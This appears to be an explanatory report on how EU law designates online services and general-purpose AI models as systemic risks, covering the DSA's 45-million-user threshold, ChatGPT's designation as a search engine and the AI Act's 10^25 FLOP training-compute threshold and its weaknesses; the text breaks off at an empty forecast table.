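# Thresholds for systemic-risk designation of AI systems, and the duties that follow

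## What does it mean to designate an AI system as a systemic risk?

Systemic-risk designation is a legal status that places extra duties on an online service or an AI model because of its scale or capability. Under laws that use it, every covered provider has a light set of duties, and a provider whose service or model passes a measured threshold has a heavier set as well. The European Union (EU) uses this design in the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which regulates online intermediaries such as social networks and search engines, and in the AI Act of 2024, which regulates artificial intelligence, including large general-purpose models. A few US states have since passed similar laws.

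The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it to studies of the bank runs of the 1930s, when the failure of one local bank brought down others. The paper cites a standard definition of systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". Both EU laws use the term less strictly, but they borrow the idea that some failures spread.

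An error in an AI system can harm more people as the system gains users. If a chatbot gives one user in a thousand the wrong polling date, it misleads ten people when it has 10,000 users and 100,000 people when it has 100 million, all before the same election. A model without a large audience of its own can also spread an error widely, because other companies build it into hiring software, lending tools and content moderation. Hacker and colleagues point out that a bias in the model then appears in all of these products at once. The EU's General Court gave a similar reason for the DSA's upper tier in a 2025 case about the pornography site XNXX, saying that such services can affect "a significant proportion of the European Union's population". *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (Palumbo, 2025) describes the line that each law draws as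 a "tipping point" between ordinary risk and systemic risk.

The law still applies below the threshold for designation. The DSA has rules for online platforms of every size, as Peers (2026) stresses, and a special regime for the biggest. The AI Act likewise imposes documentation and copyright duties on developers of general-purpose models, with some relief for open-source releases. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) notes that this relief disappears for models designated as a systemic risk.

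### The service and the model inside it

The DSA covers services that people use. Its upper tier consists of very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), which have at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU. The heavier rules in Chapter V of the AI Act apply to general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. Most people never use the model directly, and it has no users until someone builds a product around it.

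ChatGPT, a chatbot from the US company OpenAI, falls under both. On 31 August 2026 the Commission, the EU's executive body, designated it as a very large online search engine. The European Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, called it a "hybrid service" that answers prompts and can search the web to do so. A passage of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 119 AI systems as intermediary services under the Digital Services Act*, had already given a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites as an example of an online search engine.

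The service runs on OpenAI's models, which fall under the AI Act. According to Smith and colleagues, the Commission considered in 2024 that GPT-4, a model behind earlier versions of ChatGPT, exceeded the act's threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, when a developer builds its model into its own system and puts that system on the market, the model also counts as being on the market, and the duties for models apply alongside those for systems.

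A change to how ChatGPT picks and cites sources falls under the DSA, while a new model falls under the AI Act whether or not ChatGPT uses it. If another company pays for access to the model and builds its own chatbot, OpenAI still has its duties for the model, but ChatGPT's designation does not carry over to the new chatbot.

The line between a service and its model is not always clear. The user figure behind the designation counts people who use ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that these are only some of ChatGPT's European users, since many conversations don't involve a web search. The Next Web has argued that the designation therefore does not cover the conversational layer, where questions about emotional dependency and manipulative design arise. Vermeulen and Lemoine respond that Article 34 of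 the DSA requires a designated service to assess risks from its "related systems" too, and the chat function may be one. Even if it is not, they argue, the model's design affects what the search function shows, so the assessment must still consider the model.

The Commission has not yet published the decision, so the press release is the best evidence. In it, the Commission claims investigative powers over the functionalities behind the service and, where applicable, "any related system". This supports the broader reading but does not settle the question.

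In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, its built-in chatbot, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had by then produced under the DSA mentioned Grok as a potential risk. It argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026.

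X's omission of Grok from its reports also matters for the AI Act. For models embedded in designated services, Recital 118 of that act presumes that a provider has met the corresponding AI Act duties through its DSA risk management, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if the DSA assessment covers the effects of the embedded model. X's reports did not meet that condition, so anyone applying the presumption to Grok would have had to rely on documents that left Grok out. The presumption is also limited for a company like OpenAI, because a regulator can learn little from a risk assessment of ChatGPT about what other businesses do with the same model.

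### Two meanings of one phrase

The DSA contains no general definition of systemic risk. Article 34(1) instead lists four categories that a designated service must assess:

- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them media pluralism;
- negative effects on civic discourse, electoral processes and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

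The list is open-ended, so a regulator can fit a new kind of harm into it without waiting for an amendment, which is useful for a technology the drafters barely knew. But the text gives no test for when a local risk becomes systemic. Palumbo objects on constitutional grounds that, with terms this vague, companies and the Commission end up making political choices about contested values that belong to the legislature. Elections are on the list, and when Palumbo wrote, they were the only subject on which the Commission had issued guidelines for mitigating systemic risks under the DSA.

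The AI Act defines a systemic risk, in point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to society as a whole, to fundamental rights, or to public health, safety or security. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

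What counts as a systemic risk depends largely on how the word "specific" is read. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly more probable or more severe than lesser models do. This fits the act's own definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. If "specific" meant that only the most advanced models pose a given kind of risk, almost nothing would qualify, since older models can also write disinformation or help with a cyberattack. A much looser reading would include any risk that advanced models share with ordinary ones. Hacker and colleagues would prefer that reading as policy, but reject it as incompatible with the rest of the act.

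If a chatbot that produces convincing false stories about a candidate reaches tens of millions of people through a designated service, the risk falls within the DSA's category of electoral processes, regardless of how advanced the model is. Under the AI Act, the risk may be systemic if the newest models are noticeably more persuasive than older ones. If a model from two years ago would have written the stories equally well, the risk is not systemic on this reading, however serious it is.

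Hacker and colleagues say the DSA addresses "horizontal" spread, from user to user, while the AI Act addresses "vertical" spread, from a model down into applications. They think the DSA does the better job. It has no market test and does not limit systemic risk to the most advanced services.

These definitions largely explain why the two thresholds measure such different things. A law concerned with spread among people can count them, but one concerned with capability needs some measure of it. The AI Act uses training compute as a stand-in, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* calls one of the "relevant approximations". A developer can also estimate compute before anyone has used the model, whereas nobody can count users before a launch. This matters if the worry is a dangerous capability in the hands of a few people.

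A service stays above the DSA's threshold for as long as its audience is large enough. But the standard for "most advanced" rises as better models are released, so a model can drop out of the definition because of a competitor's release, even though its own users and uses have not changed.

Each threshold can miss systemic risks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) concedes this for the AI Act, accepting that some models short of the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding, the software that developers wrap around a model to extend what it can do. The DSA covers such a model only when it is part of a very large service. A modest model spread across several hundred small products would meet neither automatic threshold, because no single product would have close to 45 million users and the model would be well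 below the compute figure. Only an individual decision by the Commission could then designate it as a systemic risk.

Hacker and colleagues sensibly conclude from this that the law should keep the definition of systemic risk separate from the rule about who carries the extra duties. A threshold can spare small firms, give everyone a clear line or direct scarce enforcement staff to the most likely sources of harm. Those are good reasons to have a threshold, but they do not show that everything below it is safe.

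### Who supervises

The Commission alone supervises and enforces the systemic-risk duties under both the AI Act and the DSA. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose AI models, and any reference to the Office in the AI Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators under the DSA (Digital Services Coordinators), advises the Commission and reports each year on systemic risks and good practice in reducing them. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, works with the Commission on ChatGPT because OpenAI's European company is based in Ireland. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model it thinks poses systemic risk.

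### Threshold, status and breach

Under the DSA, meeting the threshold, being designated and being found in breach are three separate events, though news coverage tends to conflate them. The threshold depends on the size of a service's audience, and ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox all declared figures of at least 45 million. The Commission then designates the service by decision, and the extra duties begin four months after it notifies the provider, which is January 2027 for these three. Finding a breach comes later and requires an investigation.

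Under the AI Act, the first two steps nearly merge. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds the set threshold, and a model with such capabilities has systemic-risk status without any decision by the Commission. The wording of Article 51 makes these capabilities sufficient, though Hacker and colleagues argue that the model should also have to meet the full definition of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model individually if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, and the developer may later ask it to reassess.

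Neither kind of status implies wrongdoing. The European Commission's register of designated services, last updated on 6 November 2026, lists no enforcement action against Wikipedia, which has been designated since April 2023, or against ChatGPT. Of the 28 designated services, the Commission had fined three by then: X, Temu and AliExpress. It designated X in April 2023, opened formal proceedings that December, issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, more than two and a half years after designation.

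Losing the status does not end an investigation either. In May 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site whose audience had fallen below 45 million, and opened proceedings against the site the same day. The Commission issued preliminary findings in March 2026, about six months after the extra duties stopped applying.

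## How does a threshold based on user numbers work, and how did ChatGPT cross it?

The threshold of 45 million users that Stripchat fell below comes from Article 33 of the DSA. EU lawmakers set it at about 10% of the EU's population. Under Article 33(2), if the population rises or falls by at least 5% (about 22 million people) from its 2020 level, the Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of the new total.

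The procedure runs as follows:

1. Providers of online platforms and search engines publish their average monthly active recipients in the EU every six months, calculated over the previous six months.
2. If the average is 45 million or more, the Commission designates the service by decision.
3. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider.
4. If the service then stays below 45 million for a full year, the Commission can end the designation, as Search Engine Journal reports. Stripchat's extra duties stopped four months after the Commission did so.

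Companies first count their own users. The European Commission publishes each provider's figure in its register of designated services, but reserves the right to dispute how the provider calculated it. The Commission can also make its own finding, as it did when it found that Pornhub had more than 45 million users, so a company can't avoid designation just by publishing a low number.

Under Article 3(q), an "active recipient" of a search engine is someone who submits a query and sees indexed information in response. The definition sets no minimum amount of use. A person who searches once in a month counts as much as one who searches fifty times a day.

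### From 11 million to 186 million

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024 and has published a user count for that feature since then. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page on its compliance with the law.

| Period | ChatGPT search, average monthly active recipients in the EU | Relative to 45 million |
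|---|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.2 times |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 times |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 times |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 times |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 times |

OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure on 22 October 2025. According to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, the Commission replied that it was "assessing" the number and added that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company built them into a service the Commission had already designated. The Commission had made no further progress in public by 10 April 2026, when a spokesman said that language models needed analysis on a "case-by-case basis", as Williams and Meijer report in *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under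 Digital Services Act*. OpenAI published the 159.1 million figure later that month, and the Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August.

The extra duties start "by January 2027", according to the European Commission. Press reports differ on the date, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, gives the end of December 2026. January 2027 is about fifteen months after the end of the first six-month period in which ChatGPT search exceeded the threshold. The four-month grace period accounts for only a small part of that delay. For most of it, the Commission had a user figure well above 45 million but had not decided whether ChatGPT was the kind of service Article 33 covers.

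### Is a chatbot a search engine?

Article 3(j) of the DSA, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines a search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". An intermediary service carries or stores information supplied by other people. Lawmakers wrote the search engine definition before conversational AI was in wide use, and it reads like a description of Google.

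Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that whether a service counts as a search engine depends on what it does for its user. When ChatGPT searches the web, it takes a question, finds relevant pages and returns an answer with links. The definition of a search engine allows results in "any format", which can include a written summary. Theag words "in principle" mean that a search engine need not cover every site. Publishers can keep their sites out of ChatGPT's results, but they can keep them out of Google's by the same methods, and Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. Google and Bing now also include AI-written summaries in their results, so a rule that synthesised answers are not search would cast doubt on part of what these two accepted search engines do.

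Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds two arguments. The first is a precedent from December 2025, when the Commission fined X and took a "functional approach" to who counts as the provider of a service. The second is that chatbots keep readers away from the sites they draw on, with click-through rates 95.7% lower than those of traditional search on one industry estimate. This second argument is a reason to regulate chatbots, but it does little to settle what Article 3(j) means. Designation under Article 33 depends on a service's category and its number of users, and the Commission doesn't have to show harm.

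The main argument against treating ChatGPT as a search engine is that it writes new text rather than pointing to what others have published. Philipp Hacker and co-authors made a version of this argument in 2023 about hosting, the DSA's category for services that store information at a user's request. Users ask a language model for text, but the model produces it, so the provider is not hosting anything a user supplied. Lorente and Gardhouse set out this argument and try to answer it. If ChatGPT is not an intermediary of any kind, it cannot be a search engine under Article 3(j).

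Lorente and Gardhouse respond that ChatGPT does store information users supply, namely their prompts, which it needs to carry on a conversation. This argument is a little strained, since stored prompts are hardly the reason anyone wants to regulate a search engine. But the DSA doesn't specify which kind of intermediary an ordinary search engine is either, so Google Search has much the same problem. A court is unlikely to accept an objection that would also unsettle Google Search's status.

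The word "indexed" in the counting rule is harder to apply to ChatGPT. With search on, ChatGPT uses outside search providers that keep an index. With search off, the model answers from patterns retained from its training data, and usually nobody can trace a given statement to a source. Lorente and Gardhouse think answering this way is close enough to looking something up in an index, and cite research suggesting that models retrieve some facts from their parameters in a fairly orderly way.

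This is the weakest part of the functional case. A model without web access does not search websites, and it contains no information published after its training data ends. The argument relies on Recital 119 of the AI Act, but that recital describes a chatbot that does perform searches. A recital can also only guide interpretation, not create a rule, and this one belongs to a different law passed two years after the DSA.

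The Commission explains its "hybrid service" answer in a single paragraph of its press release, which EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, has reposted. The Commission bases its reasoning on the search function and does not claim that every chat is a search. This is consistent with an earlier Agence Europe article, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, in which a Commission source said ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send a user to a website on request.

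The regulator has settled the debate over the label for OpenAI's duties in January 2027, and Slaughter and May, another law firm, treats the debate as over. But as of February 2026, no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI, according to Verfassungsblog.

The Commission could also have called ChatGPT an online platform. Paying users can build custom versions of it, called custom GPTs, and publish them for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this makes ChatGPT a host that disseminates users' content to the public, and so a platform as well as a search engine. The Commission's "hybrid" is narrower, since it designated ChatGPT only as a search engine. The platform route has a practical difficulty, because the number of people who use custom GPTs is unknown. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* points out another difficulty,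 which is that the platform label would have brought the legal protection that hosts have for other people's content.

### What the count leaves out

OpenAI counts only the people who use ChatGPT's search. Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, because ChatGPT often searches automatically. They cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of prompts.

The share of prompts that trigger a search can differ from the share of users who trigger one, though, because someone who asks ten questions in a month and triggers a search with only one of them is already an active recipient. The figure leaves out people who trigger no searches that month, and the published total gives no way to estimate how many there are. Including them makes no difference to whether ChatGPT is designated, but it could for an assistant with 60 million users in the EU, half of whom see search results.

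Counting the users of one feature of a larger product is normal under the DSA. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the 51.7 million users of Channels, its broadcasting feature. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that Snapchat's designation is likewise based on its social networking component, not its messaging service.

People who have not logged in are harder to count. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits. Adding the two would overcount people, because one person can make several visits and may appear in both figures. LinkedIn clears the threshold on logged-in users alone, but only by 200,000. OpenAI publishes one total, without explaining how it treats people who are logged out or who use ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop. That total is 185.6 million, so even a large error would leave ChatGPT designated. Roblox, at 46.6 million,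 would fall below the threshold if its count were 4% too high.

The figure also leaves out people who use OpenAI's models through programming interfaces, which let other companies send requests from their own software. For example, people who talk to an airline's chatbot built this way count as users of the airline's service.

### The courts on user counts

The General Court, the EU's lower court, has ruled for the Commission in two cases that bear on the threshold. The first concerned Zalando, a German fashion retailer that sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers. Only the outside sellers' part is an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted more than 83 million active recipients. Zalando calculated about 30 million, based on the outside sellers' share of the value of sales.

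The General Court ruled for the Commission in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), some products had one page shared by all their sellers, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando could not tell who had seen outside sellers' information and who had not, so the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million people as having seen it. Sales were a poor measure of this, since a shopper can look at a listing without buying.

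The ruling puts the burden of separating users on the company that has the data, which seems right because a provider could otherwise benefit from keeping poor records. Zalando still has a fair complaint about the wider system, telling Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method leads to "incoherent, uneven application of the law". The register partly supports this, since LinkedIn splits its users by login, Booking.com appears only as "above 45", and most services give one unexplained total. The court nevertheless rejected Zalando's argument that the rules were too uncertain to be lawful.

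Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in November 2025. It argues that the General Court interpreted third-party content too broadly, which could bring media companies and supermarkets under the DSA, according to Retail Gazette's *Zalando escalates DSA dispute to EU Court of Justice* (2025). The register now lists 74.5 million for Zalando's retail and 26.8 million for its third-party content. If the second number is the right one to use, Zalando is well below the threshold.

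Amazon challenged the threshold itself. It accepted that its store had more than 45 million users but argued that marketplaces do not create the kind of risks the rules are meant to address (Pingen, *GC*, 2025). The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. It found the distinction by user numbers "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate" because a platform of that size may expose many people to illegal content (Court of Justice of the European Union, *DSA*, 2025). The court accepted that the duties can be costly but found the cost justified.

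The judges applied a light test, asking whether lawmakers had made an obvious mistake. They did not have to decide whether 45 million is a better number than 30 million or 60 million. How much the judgment settled about systemic risk itself is disputed. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, replies to a reading of the judgment by the DSA Observatory, a research project.

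The Commission appealed even though it had won. It says the judges should not have let Amazon use a case about its own designation to challenge provisions of the DSA, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Commission succeeds, companies will find it harder to contest the threshold when they challenge their own designation.

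After these judgments, a chatbot provider seems unlikely to succeed with a challenge based on user numbers. It has a better chance of contesting its classification as a search engine, since both companies ran marketplaces and neither case depended on what a search engine is.

### Other assistants

ChatGPT is the only standalone AI assistant among the 28 designated services. The other two designated search engines are Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* describes Microsoft's Copilot as embedded in Bing and Google's Gemini as part of Google's services. Grok is built into X, which reports 115.1 million users. These figures cover the whole host service, so they don't show how many people use its assistant.

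An assistant built into a designated service may not need a user count of its own. The Commission source who likened ChatGPT to a search engine also said that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, "as Grok is". On that view, the provider deals with the assistant as part of the host service, and the host's user count determines whether the threshold is met. The same model could then be covered in a popular app but fall below the threshold in a separate app with 20 million users.

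The Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT applies readily to other standalone assistants that can search the web. Mondaq, a legal news service, advises companies with such products to expect designation eventually, and quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, saying that it "will not hesitate to designate any platform that meets the threshold". A provider would still need 45 million active recipients, and the Zalando ruling could matter more to that count than it did for OpenAI. If the ruling survives the appeal and the Commission applies it to search engines, a company that cannot tell which of its users saw search results risks having all of them counted.

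## How does a threshold based on training compute work, and how well does it track risk?

The AI Act bases its presumption of high-impact capabilities on a model's training compute rather than its number of users. Article 51(2) sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), counted cumulatively over all of the model's training. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal critique of the threshold, mistakenly describes this total as a speed, in operations per second.

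Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. PPC Land reports that the notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". If the developer doesn't give notice, the Commission can designate the model anyway.

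Developers may have to give notice before their model has been trained. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, commissioned outside experts to study this and related questions, and their work informed the Commission's guidance. In one of these studies, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) conclude that a developer can be confident about total training compute shortly before the main training run, once it has committed the chips. At that stage, it can argue against designation only by comparing the planned model with existing ones. They therefore recommend an early notice, followed by a fuller report after training.

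The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of a law without new legislation. Article 51(3), as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or greater hardware efficiency. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers reach a given capability with less compute, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it lets more developers pass 10^25.

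### Estimating the compute

The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable values that a model learns, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more, which gives the six in the formula. Two examples fall on either side of the threshold:

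- With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The presumption applies.
- With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The presumption does not apply.

The larger model is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Erben and colleagues compared the simple estimate of its training compute with a detailed calculation, which gave 4.06 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The two figures differ by about 6%, which matters only for a model very close to the threshold.

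Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. Training a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 70-billion-parameter model took despite being a much larger model.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed the chips achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, a normal rate, those chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, which xAI had by July 2024, would need about three days.

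The European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach to estimating training compute in an annex to its guidelines. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates so that a regulator can look for discrepancies. Across 23 models, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. Recital 111 of the act includes work intended to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and generating synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned experiments and any synthetic data that other models could reuse. They would exclude the data partly for practical reasons, since a developer may generate a hundred answers and keep only one. But they acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data, so a developer just below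 the threshold would be unwise to rely on their narrower count.

### Why count compute at all?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is currently the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. Heim also co-wrote the later Joint Research Centre study, which has the same main title.

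Training compute correlates most strongly with how well a model predicts the next token, which is its basic task. Errors fall steadily as compute grows, as Erben and colleagues illustrate with 231 language models. Compute is more weakly linked to average scores across many practical tests, and it is a poor predictor of performance on any single task. This limits what a regulator can learn from a compute figure, because a systemic risk may depend on one ability, such as finding flaws in software. A high figure is still a good reason to test a model.

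Hiding a large training run is difficult because it occupies thousands of chips for months, cloud companies keep billing records, and employees know about it. A regulator could also investigate models that perform much better than their declared compute would predict. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, and the AI Act gives the Commission no clear power to demand cloud companies' records. Without access to the hardware, the Commission can only check a developer's documents against each other. It would probably notice a huge undeclared run, but might not notice a developer that under-reported its compute by 30%.

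### Do newer training methods defeat the threshold?

After some technical changes, the Commission could restore the match between compute and capability by choosing a different threshold. Other changes make models trained with the same compute differ so much in capability that no single threshold can sort them.

As algorithms become more efficient, it takes less compute to reach a given capability. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. To keep covering new models with that capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, which would also bring in old models that nobody worries about.

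The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its threshold has to rise as those models grow. Developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train bigger models, and the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The drawback of raising the threshold is that a capability that worried regulators in one year's largest models will later appear in models far below the threshold. Erben and colleagues accept this and would use other regulatory tools for those models.

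Distillation makes training compute a poor proxy for the capabilities of some models. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that this can reduce the training compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. On that estimate, a student trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, could match a model trained from scratch with 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

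They recommend accounting for the saving when calculating a student's compute. This would close much of the loophole, but ten is the top of the range, so multiplying every student's compute by ten would overstate it for many. Erben and colleagues would add only the compute the teacher uses while helping to train the student, not the compute used to train the teacher. That is easier to measure but leaves most of the loophole open. The loophole matters less if the teacher is above the threshold, because the Commission then at least knows that the capability exists.

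**Reinforcement learning** has so far mostly changed the training compute total. It improves a model by rewarding good answers, and developers use it to teach models to reason through problems. The compute counts towards the threshold because developers use it before release, but a careless estimate can miss it. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute, whereas an estimate based on hardware use includes both steps.

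The more serious concern is that reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability for little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model, R1, to training after the initial stage, and Erben and colleagues say the improvement was disproportionately large. They warn that compute thresholds would no longer work if developers stopped building larger base models and relied on low-compute improvements to old ones. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, and a strong base model still seemed necessary.

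But their own accounting rules could make such a change harder to spot. The rules would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks for it. R1's extra training used about 20%.

**Compute spent when a model answers** undermines training compute as a proxy even more. A model can do better if it reasons for longer, or writes many answers and picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than would normally be efficient can replace a factor of about 100 in training compute. Within limits, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^26. The result depends on how much a user is willing to pay for an answer, which training compute doesn't measure.

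Pistillo and Villalobos want the law to take into account the compute used to run a model. But a developer cannot know before release how long its customers will run the model, so the threshold would lose one of its main advantages. Erben and colleagues exclude this compute for a similar reason, since it is used downstream of the developer. Cost limits the problem for mass-market chatbots, whose providers would have to pay for the extra compute on every answer, but someone looking for a single serious flaw in widely used software has much more reason to pay.

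### From capability to risk

Even an exact measure of capability would not show how much harm a model might do. Carey points out that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could pose a systemic risk inside critical infrastructure, while one trained with more might pose none. Carey also objects that developers cannot tell from the number which risks they are meant to prevent under the law.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that neither the EU's figure nor the 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order had a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues answer that compute is still a workable way to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, but they concede that researchers poorly understand how capability relates to systemic risk.

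That defence is reasonable for dangers that grow with capability, such as skilled help with a cyberattack, but it does not fit some of the most obvious election risks, such as a chatbot giving voters the wrong polling date. A weaker model is, if anything, more likely to make that mistake. The presumption will not help the Commission find such a model, though the Commission could still designate it individually.

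### When someone modifies an existing model

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address when such a company takes on duties of its own. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if its modification takes more than one-third as much compute as training the original model.

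If a company that modifies a model does not know how much compute was used to train the original and cannot estimate it, the limit is one-third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and one-third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields. A company that passes the limit usually has to document only its own changes. If the original is a systemic-risk model, however, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

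For Llama 3.1 405B, one-third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could spend more compute on modifying that model than the EU's threshold for a new one and still not become a provider. If the company did not know how much compute Meta used, its limit would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either limit. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of the model took about 1% of its initial training compute.

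The rule spares small companies that adapt a model for their own products, but it also misses some important changes. Later training made up 20% of R1's total compute, which equals 25% of the compute spent on its base model and is below the one-third threshold. A company that did the same proportion of further training on someone else's model would not become its provider, even if the model's reasoning improved greatly.

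Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower limit of 15% for US rules. They found that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute. An improvement that small would be a weak reason to impose the full set of duties, but judging by R1, some kinds of training achieve much more with a similar share.

### How many models exceed the threshold?

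Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, including six released in the previous two months. A year later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number up to 2028. They assume that the total compute available for AI grows about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of two estimates that range from 3.4 to 6.3. They assign 40% of this total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest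 used about 90% of the training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to produce the ranges below.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
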